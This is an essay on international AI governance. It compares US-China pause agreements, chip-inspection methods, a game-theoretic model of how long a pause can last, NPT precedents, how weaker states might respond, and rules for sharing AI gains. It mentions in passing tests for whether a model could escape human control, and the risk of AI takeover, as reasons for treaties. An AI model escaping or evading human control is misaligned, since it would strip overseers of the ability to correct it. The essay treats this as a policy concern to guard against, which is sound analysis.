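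Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. He invited critics to propose something better. He argued that published research and the mutual threat to compute would be a significant improvement on the present even without a procedure, and that governments could muddle through the rest case by case.

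The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. Giving a rival the power to wreck the economy is a definite danger, whereas the danger from the rival's AI is vague and uncertain. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might destroy everyone's compute because its own economy depended less on compute, or it might fear that an unstable American president would do so on a whim. Radar can detect a missile launch, but leaders would learn of a dangerous advance in AI from experts who often disagree.

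The critic fears that China would use the threat too readily, while Forethought fears that it would not use it at all. Both could be right at different times, because China's decision would depend heavily on what it stood to lose at the time.

Kokotajlo is probably right that Plan A would be better than no agreement if both countries joined, but that does not answer the objection that they would refuse to join. MIRI's draft suggests a partial remedy. It would keep continual learning off the list of approved methods until neither government objected, so the Chinese company would have to wait and no one would need to make threats. Plan A could adopt this default without setting up a court or giving a third country the deciding vote. The drawback is that each government could hold back its rival's best ideas while claiming to be cautious. The default also would not help settle accusations of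 cheating, because delay benefits the accused.

### A joint laboratory, a conditional treaty and sabotage

The two countries could share a laboratory instead of watching each other's. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It is the modern proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. The consortium would end the race between its members and let each see everything the others learned. But the host country could seize it, and if a country left, its scientists would take their knowledge home. Scher and colleagues object that scientists in a shared laboratory would not know how to control superintelligence any better than those in a private one. They do mention that the world might set up an internationally monitored project before lifting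 the ban they propose.

A conditional treaty would require much less at the start. States would agree now to stop further training if AI reached a dangerous level of ability, for example if tests showed that a model could escape human control. Like any early agreement, it would be easier to sign before anyone knew who would lead than to keep afterwards, and the leader would have a strong incentive to dispute the test results. The MIRI draft raises the more basic difficulty that a test can identify a dangerous model only after someone has built it. Governments would then have to control every copy of the model as well as stop further training.

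Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the two countries might restrain each other without a treaty. If either tried to gain dominance through AI, its rival could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it could be stable if governments told each other in advance how they would escalate, kept data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them. Plan A would deliberately create this vulnerability and tie it to agreed rules, whereas under sabotage alone each government would have to guess how much progress the other would tolerate.

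| Proposal | What each side gives up | What each side gains | Who decides disputes | Third states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Both stop advancing. The US gives up extending its lead, and China its route to better chips | Nobody builds superintelligence first | The US and China, each with a veto, then force | Members keep inspected chips but have no vote. Others get no chips and risk attack |
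| Plan A | The US gives up its lead in compute and methods. Both give up secrecy and put their data centres in the other's reach | Growth without a race. China also gets near-parity | Leaders bargain case by case | Observers with access, income and data centres |
| Joint laboratory | Their own most advanced programmes | A share in everything the laboratory learns | The laboratory's members | They may join and share the benefits, but not build their own |
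| Conditional treaty | Little at first, then the right to continue | Assurance that the rival must stop too | Whoever judges the tests | They may join. Most have nothing to stop |
| Sabotage | The safety of their own data centres | The power to stop a rival's sudden bid for dominance | Each government alone | No say, though all benefit if terrorists cannot get chips |

### Why would China sign, and what if it catches up?

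MIRI and the AI Futures Project expect governments to agree for different reasons. Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing it, but they expect both to act once their leaders understand the danger, whoever is ahead. The AI Futures Project also expects Chinese leaders to worry about losing control and about upheaval at home, but it adds that China would gain from an enforced tie because it expects to lose the race. In its scenario, the United States has a large lead in both models and compute by 2029.

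Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders have the first of these worries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. A speech like this is easy to give, and it is a much smaller step than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, let alone moving those data centres to Canada.

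The second motive depends on China staying behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at about eight months and leaves open whether the lead will grow. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other things that an AI economy would need. A confident, rising power might not believe that a few months' delay would make it lose everything, even if that were true.

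Kokotajlo conceded that his argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not see that a gap of months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the party falling behind usually does. The critic accepted this. But both governments must be willing at the same time, and a change in the lead may only make Beijing reluctant instead of Washington.

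The terms that attract China also make Plan A riskier for the United States. Forethought points out that China would nearly catch up in compute and also get America's published algorithms. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed any compute, China would be much better placed to win than it is today. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but it would prefer a version that stays closer to the present balance between the two countries. That version would be easier to sell in Washington but less attractive to Beijing, because it would leave China further from parity.

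## How long could rivals keep an agreement while computing power grows?

A pause on AI development can last only while each country could catch the other cheating in time to respond. This gets harder as computing power grows, because a secret project started in the third year of a pause would have many more chips than one started in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to work out how long two rivals could keep such a pause. In its main example, they could keep it for about 19 months, compared with the five years that the pause in Plan A would last.

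### What inspectors would have to show

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing, and to be reasonably sure that nobody is running a hidden project elsewhere.

Locating declared chips needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. New chips are also fairly easy to track from the few factories that make them, and only three companies make the memory they need. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

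Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors store a short mathematical fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a building. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprint. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of tapping this traffic at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, though traffic between chips inside the building is harder to record.

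Inspectors might also want to rerun some of the declared work, which would require a data centre that both sides trust. Chips that count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are generally the least ready. The most speculative idea that Scher and Thiergart discuss is an AI inspector that both governments trust to examine secret models and report only whether they comply.

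Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden projects to fail first as AI comes to need less compute. If inspectors can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can cut its power as a last resort, but they can't do that to a building they haven't found. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. One public search located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities and traced over three-quarters of the chips to a company. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

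### When inspection reveals too much

A government may refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that they help the other side win a war. In their model, if inspectors could learn only whether a country was cheating, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspectors could often learn more, because countries often keep other secrets in the same places.

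Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was still hiding something, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

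Between the world wars, governments limited battleships because spies could easily see them being built, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

American and Soviet negotiators worked around this problem in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty restricted where inspectors could go. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

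A large data centre is visible from outside, a little like a battleship, but it may hold a company's models, its customers' data and military work. Inspectors could steal any of these or learn where best to sabotage the building. A fingerprint of the data centre's network traffic is probably the closest equivalent to the sensor used to inspect missiles, since inspectors could store it without reading the data. Rerunning the computations to check them would expose more. A neutral inspector could help, but only if both governments believed that it would report cheating and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it.

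### How growing compute shortens the warning

In Gan's model, if a leader stops developing AI, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first but slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy, so closing the gap takes longer than six months. In a simpler version with constant speeds, catching up takes (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times as long as the original lead, where *u* is the initial pace of diffusion divided by the pace of the follower's own research. When *u* is 4, this is about 2.

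Now suppose that both countries agree to pause for 36 months, but keep installing chips and doing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower complies for two years before cheating, it will still be six months behind, but it will need only 5.74 months to catch up. Unlike the shift in power in the ten-period example, this one can't be seen by comparing only the two countries' best models.

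Gan then calculates when a country would gain by cheating. Each country values an honest pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, the leader restarts and both end up in the race. With a 32 per cent chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors therefore need only a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project within the window to remove the incentive to cheat, though at that rate they would still miss about two in three of the governments that cheated anyway.

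As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of success, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because a pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
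| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep cooperating through month 31.8. The model no longer applies at that point because a secret project would not have time to catch up before the pause's scheduled end, not because the agreement fails. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree in the first place. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a secret project, cooperation could last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

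The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Cooperation would then be worth more to both sides, and they could sustain it until month 25.5.

Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. A government worried about Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would consider inspection more burdensome than it is in the model, and might refuse it from the start.

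### Why equal rivals have less time

The follower in the main example is slow to catch up because it relies on the leader's ideas. If it had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research, it could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Its research would not slow as it approached the leader, and would speed up as its compute grew. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

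If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. The time the other country has to respond then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement would work at Gan's basic monitoring cost. If it took a 12-month lead, the countries could cooperate until month 12.4, and if it took an 18-month lead, until month 22.8.

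### Where the numbers come from

Gan's dates rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and to control over AI. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the limit could fall to month 12.4. Compute may also grow more slowly than Gan assumes, which would give both sides more time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, compared with the six months Gan assumes.

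The model also assumes that being overtaken is a serious defeat. In Gan's simulation, the leader could wait all 36 months, fall behind, and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

The results depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The main example gives a race a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chance is 80 per cent, as in the scenario from which Gan took several inputs, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the chance is 28 per cent, the countries have much less to gain from a pause, and the agreement lasts almost no time. Gan's finding that the window shrinks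 is much more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from assuming that compute grows while both countries' AI stands still.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Gan's limits all fall well short of five years, but Plan A would let compute grow more slowly. A hundredfold increase between 2033 and 2040 would mean compute doubling about every 13 months. Gan's formula for equal rivals suits Plan A fairly well, because both countries would work under the same ceiling. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, slower growth raises the limit from 12.4 months to about 23. Also halving the cost of monitoring raises it to about 50, still less than the planned 60. The real limit could be lower, because Plan A pauses when AI is roughly as able as the best human experts. Gan's model stops at about that level, where it assumes research is ten times as fast as at the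 start for the same compute.

Plan A's own estimate is more reassuring, with China needing over a decade to gain a decisive advantage using the 1.5 per cent of chips it might hide. Gan's follower catches up in a year, though its own research is worth only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gan's follower only has to draw level with a leader that has stopped, and gets most of the way by using the leader's ideas, while Plan A's secret project has to go much further. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would also stay the same size, so Gan's window would shrink more slowly.

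Better methods could still make hidden chips more powerful. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a fixed stock of chips would in effect double in power every seven or eight months. Plan A tries to slow this kind of progress, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot prevent it in small secret data centres. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, countries will no longer be able to verify such a deal.

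The figure of 1.5 per cent also looks optimistic given how many chips have already been smuggled. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. Smugglers falsify the customer records that Plan A would use to trace chips. Some of the smuggled chips may be in data centres large enough for satellites to find, and smuggled chips will make up a smaller share of China's total as it adds more. But if China hid 15 per cent of its chips instead of 1.5, a decade of warning could shrink to about two years, by the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the compute means about five times the speed.

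## Would weaker states join, resist or hedge?

A deal between the United States and China would also depend on the other 191 members of the United Nations. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped developing AI, the next country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to join once those states understand the danger, with offers of security and AI infrastructure for those that hesitate and sanctions for those that refuse. Political scientists disagree about whether weaker states behave this way. Some expect them to join a strong state that restrains itself, some expect them to combine against it, and others expect them to avoid choosing.

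### Three predictions

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) studies what states do after winning great wars, when they suddenly have far more power than anyone else. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that bind everyone, itself included. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they may accept an order led by the winner if its institutions make both less likely. The winner gives up some immediate gains in return for rules that suit it and may outlast its lead. Ikenberry says that such institutions "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses a dispute knows it has not lost everything.

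For an AI leader's offer to work this way, other states would have to see that the leader had accepted limits it could not easily drop. A right to inspect its most powerful systems, or a vote on their military use, might be enough, but cheap access to its models would not. Ikenberry thinks that institutions bind democracies more tightly than other states. That should make an American offer more believable than a Chinese one, although no president can guarantee what the next one will do.

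Ikenberry also asks why weaker states would sign early. If they expect the leader to decline, they could wait for better terms. With AI, many might instead expect the leader to pull further ahead, in which case they should sign soon. A government that expects cheap copies of the leader's AI to spread can wait.

His main evidence is that Western Europe and Japan stayed close to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though America then led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries. He mentions another explanation, that the United States was too strong to oppose. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised the book but doubted that institutions like NATO limit a dominant state. The difference between the two explanations would matter in an AI settlement, since states that joined only because resistance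 looked hopeless would leave as soon as they could.

Walt's *The origins of alliances* gives more reason to expect resistance. He studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to join together against a threatening power than to ally with it. How threatening a state looks depends on its strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and what it seems to want. Foreign aid and shared ideology mattered less, which suggests that offers of money or free AI may not be enough to win states over.

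On Walt's view, the leader would mainly have to look less dangerous. It could accept checks on its AI cyber weapons or help other countries defend themselves against such weapons. Cyberattacks can come from anywhere, so distance would protect weaker states less than it used to, and an AI leader might alarm countries that previously had little to fear from it. But a state that wants to resist the United States needs partners, and China is the strongest one available. Japan has more to fear from China than from the United States, so it might respond to an American lead in AI by moving closer to the United States.

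The historian Paul Schroeder denied that weaker states usually combine against a strong power. Many smaller states hedge, which means keeping ties with several sides to avoid depending on one. Singapore, for example, hosts American warships and trades heavily with China. A government that hedged in AI might rent American models, run Chinese ones on its own computers and keep a small research programme going. This requires at least two suppliers that don't demand exclusivity. A leading state that did demand it would have to compensate the other state for its lost independence. It could get cooperation on something narrow, such as stopping chip smugglers, by offering much less.

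### An openly unequal treaty

The main precedent for a bargain that gives members different rights is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Any other country has to join without nuclear weapons, and each nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block any amendment.

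Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may not make them, receive them or seek help in making them. They must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty gave its first members 180 days to start negotiating inspection agreements and another 18 months to bring them into force. The five nuclear powers do not have to accept such inspections.

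The others got much vaguer commitments in return. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members with the technology to helping the rest, especially developing countries. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline and no number of weapons. Article V offered cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, at a price that excluded the cost of research. Engineers at the time hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours, but the idea came to nothing. A list of benefits in an AI settlement could become outdated in the same way.

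Most countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many did not want nuclear weapons, some already had American or Soviet protection, and all of them gained if their neighbours also went without them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, for which the treaty requires only three months' notice.

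India eventually got much of what members had received for giving up the bomb. In 1995 the members had agreed that a country without recognised nuclear status should have to accept inspection of all its nuclear material before receiving nuclear supplies. Many suppliers ignored this condition after the United States set out in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India, according to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020). An AI leader would be similarly tempted to make an exception for a large country that refused to join.

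### How the 1995 extension was won

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, a majority of members could make it permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The United States wanted it permanent. Many developing countries feared that the nuclear powers would then keep their weapons for ever, and preferred another 25 years with the possibility of renewal. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026) recalls that he and a colleague had recommended another option to South Africa's foreign minister, under which the treaty would continue in periods of perhaps 15 years. Each period would require a new vote in favour, so members could withhold their votes if disarmament stalled.

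South Africa had unusual standing because it had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In February 1995 President Clinton and Colin Powell, a recently retired American general, wrote to Nelson Mandela to ask for his support. At a meeting in April the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, rejected his foreign minister's preference for a limited extension. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to put at risk, and proposed attaching a set of principles that would carry moral weight without being conditions. Du Preez, who helped draft the principles and is not a neutral witness, says there is no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind.

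The United States might have lost an open vote. Canada claimed to have collected signatures supporting permanence from 103 of the 175 delegations, but it kept the list private, and many of the delegates who signed had no instructions from their capitals. Two campaign groups reviewed the public statements and found only 63 to 73 delegations clearly in favour, fewer than the 89 needed for a majority by du Preez's count. The conference president built a compromise on South Africa's proposal so that nobody would have to vote.

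Arab states wanted action on Israel's nuclear weapons. Fourteen of them drafted a resolution, but the conference adopted a weaker version put forward by the United States, Russia and Britain, according to the Acronym Institute. The adopted text called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arab states still describe this resolution as the reason they agreed to permanent extension.

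On 11 May, 174 of the 178 members approved the package without a vote. It made the treaty permanent, strengthened the five-yearly reviews and listed goals for disarmament, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and talks on ending production of material for bombs. Rauf and Johnson call the decisions "interlinked but not conditional". Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The extension remains permanent because it was not conditional on meeting these goals.

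Du Preez accepts that permanence weakened the other members' leverage, but points out that a 25-year extension would have come up for renewal at the 2022 review conference, which failed, so the treaty might have lapsed. An expiry date gives weaker states leverage only if they can credibly threaten to let the agreement end, and most of them would have been less safe without the treaty.

The 2026 NPT review conference also failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that it deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences each broke down over a single regional issue. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Yet nearly every country remains a member, so an unequal treaty can evidently survive decades of resentment.

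Advanced AI would be harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Most countries lost no income by forgoing the bomb, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a large part of its future economy. It would also find it harder to tell whether its neighbours were complying with the agreement.

### Chips in return for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI and takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their most capable AI to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. An international body would set the standards and send inspectors, while national governments would write and enforce the laws.

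The plan depends on the threat of losing access to chips. If a member broke the rules, the others could expel it and cut off its supply. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

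O'Keefe wants the countries that expect to receive benefits to lead in deciding what those benefits should be. They might choose subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He warns that some developing countries think the IAEA's programmes of this kind fell short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also sees a risk in generous benefits, because a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

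A leader can reduce this danger by offering only what it can take back. It might let another country use an older model over the internet, limit the speed, monitor the requests and switch off the service if the country misbehaves. This is benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was. But a benefit that can be withdrawn also gives the leader power over any country that depends on it.

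Suppose a state gets 40 a year from its own AI programme, and a leader offers access worth 100 a year if the state closes that programme. Once the programme has closed and its staff have left, the state would get only 10 a year without the leader's AI. The leader could then charge almost 90 a year for access, and the state would have to pay, leaving it with just over 10. A state that foresees this will refuse unless it also receives something worth at least 30 a year that the leader cannot take back, which would bring its total back to the 40 it gets now.

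A country asked to give up its AI programme may want protection in case the offer ends. This could be a form of power-sharing, such as a copy of the model on its own computers, a veto over how the leader uses its strongest systems, or enough chips to restart the programme. A very large payment in advance might also be enough, though it would start to blur the distinction between sharing power and sharing benefits. For a country with no AI programme to give up, benefit-sharing may be enough, since it loses little if the offer ends. The countries whose restraint matters most have something to lose, so they are the most likely to demand power. Paying them for restraint also gives other countries an incentive to start programmes so that they can be paid to give them up.

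American policy advice has mostly favoured offering other countries benefits. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that would stop them from overtaking America in compute. It also suggested supplying useful applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier-scale compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states", but warned that excessive controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets. A country that Washington fears losing as a customer therefore has some bargaining power, even if it contributes nothing to chip production.

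### Building together

Middle-sized economies could try to build the strongest models themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) argues that countries such as France, Germany, Canada and South Korea must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid it, their economies and armed forces could fall behind. By pooling chips, researchers and data, they could produce a competitive model and share control of it.

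No country in this group could easily afford the effort alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers behind it will cost over $20 billion. They describe these figures as unreliable and quote the head of Anthropic as expecting runs of $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That minimum total of 500,000 chips equals about 2.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count in the world today. The blueprint relies on focused research to make up some of the difference, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it came close to the leading models for less money.

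The blueprint's evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number would include a French scientist who has spent twenty years in California, whom the partnership would have to persuade to move home.

The partnership's most serious weakness is that it would still depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Washington could therefore stop it or permit it on conditions, though it might prefer a friendly partnership to seeing these countries buy from China. Even a model slightly behind the best would improve the members' outside option, and so their share of any later deal, without their needing to threaten anyone with it.

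### A second supplier

Buying AI from China is much cheaper than building it, and may be good enough for ordinary business. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so a government can run one on its own computers without worrying that the developer will switch it off. Abecassis and colleagues note that even American startups increasingly use Chinese models. This alternative makes an American offer of revocable access less valuable and a threat to withdraw it weaker. The threat to withhold chips is weakened less, because a large country still needs many chips to run a downloaded model.

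Weaker states that hedge may not be able to rely on a second supplier of AI for long. Abecassis and colleagues expect that once open models become powerful enough to help build weapons, security agencies will press governments to stop their release. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year. A settlement between the United States and China could also cut off new open models, since any agreement to contain dangerous AI would probably restrict open releases from both countries. Hedging states may therefore lose most of their room for manoeuvre when the two powers settle.

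China has also proposed an institution that other countries could join, a world organisation for AI cooperation that it wanted to host in Shanghai. Its premier, Li Qiang, presented the proposal in July 2025 as a way to share AI with developing countries. This appeals to the many governments that care more about acquiring AI than about restricting it. Ikenberry's argument suggests judging the organisation more strictly, by whether China could ever lose an important vote there. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China has enough votes to block major decisions by itself.

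Several governments hedged openly in 2026. In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. The United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on chip and mineral supplies, in January, and India joined in February. Both also belong to BRICS, whose members include China and Russia. These moves did not create an alliance against the United States or China, and joining Pax Silica did not oblige anyone to limit the AI they build.

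### What weaker states can bargain with

Scher and colleagues propose a two-member Executive Council that could expand to include states with "specific leverage over AI development". Some countries clearly have such leverage, but these rough estimates suggest that much of it will lose value.

| What they hold | Main holders | How long it might keep its value |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the chip supply chain | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Several years, less if AI speeds up the building of rival factories |
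| Energy and land for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, the Nordic countries | Until the leaders can build enough at home |
| Minerals | Chile, Congo, Indonesia | A decade or more, unless substitutes appear |
| Ability to build frontier AI | Europe, Japan and South Korea, if they pool resources | As long as they stay within a year or two of the leaders |
| Consent and votes | Every state | As long as the leaders want willing cooperation |

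Control of the chip supply chain is the strongest of these today, but the states that have it can't use it freely. Taiwan depends on American protection, and the Dutch company ASML uses American technology in its machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands can ask Washington for better terms much more easily than they can threaten to side with Beijing. Any threat to cut off supplies would also give both leaders a reason to replace these suppliers sooner. China is already trying to build an independent chip industry, and O'Keefe lists its success as a possible problem for his plan.

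A country with spare electricity has the most influence before companies build data centres there, while they can still choose between sites. Afterwards it could turn off the power or seize the buildings, but the chips inside would be outdated within a few years and no company would send it new ones. Its territory probably gives it more lasting leverage if the original contract guarantees it a share of the computing capacity.

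Minerals should hold their value longer, because new mines take many years to open and an AI boom would need huge amounts of metal for robots, batteries and power lines. But China refines much of the world's cobalt, lithium and rare earths, so countries that only mine the ore have less influence than you would expect from their reserves.

Votes and consent are the only assets every state has. Small states used theirs at San Francisco in 1945 to win concessions on everything except the great powers' control over force, and the NPT's members used theirs in 1995 to get promises they could not enforce. An AI leader might want other governments to admit inspectors, arrest smugglers and refuse to shelter a forbidden project. It would need their help until its own AI could find hidden projects.

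The states that hold these assets would have more leverage if they bargained together. Chile's lithium and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines are useful at different times, so a group with both could hold out for longer. But the Dutch government could probably get a good deal alone, and would then have little reason to hold out for Malawi, which has no chip industry and only one of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly.

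## How could the gains be divided among nations?

Negotiators could divide the gains from AI equally among people or among states, in proportion to present income, by contribution to the technology, by need, or by bargaining strength. These rules give very different results. Governments would also have to decide whether to share money, computing power or ownership, and that choice matters at least as much for a state's security as the rule for dividing them.

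### An example with three parties

Suppose the leader has 300 million people and an income of $30 trillion a year, its rival has 1.4 billion people and $20 trillion, and the rest of the world has 6.3 billion people and $60 trillion. These are rough figures for the United States, China and everyone else. Suppose also that AI raises the world's income tenfold, from $110 trillion to $1,100 trillion.

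| Rule (trillions of dollars a year) | Leader | Rival | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Equal shares per person | 41 | 193 | 866 |
| Equal shares per state (193 states) | 6 | 6 | 1,089 |
| By present income | 300 | 200 | 600 |
| By compute, if the parties hold 70, 20 and 10 per cent | 770 | 220 | 110 |
| By need: $50,000 per person first, then three equal parts | 258 | 298 | 543 |
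| Equal gains for each party | 360 | 350 | 390 |
| Equal gains, if the leader could reach 500 alone | 673 | 193 | 233 |

### Equal shares for people or for states

The case for equal shares per person starts from the luck of where people are born. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He thought they would allow economic inequality only where it helped the worst off. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), applied this reasoning between countries. Nobody deserves to be born above an oil field, so people who did not know which country they would live in would agree to share natural resources. Being born in a country with several leading AI companies is a similar kind of luck.

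But Rawls's rule does not always favour equal shares. Suppose the leader expects to keep only $41 trillion, so it builds far less AI and the world's income reaches $200 trillion. An equal share would then be $25,000 per person. If the parties instead divided the full $1,100 trillion in proportion to present income, people in the rest of the world would average about $95,000.

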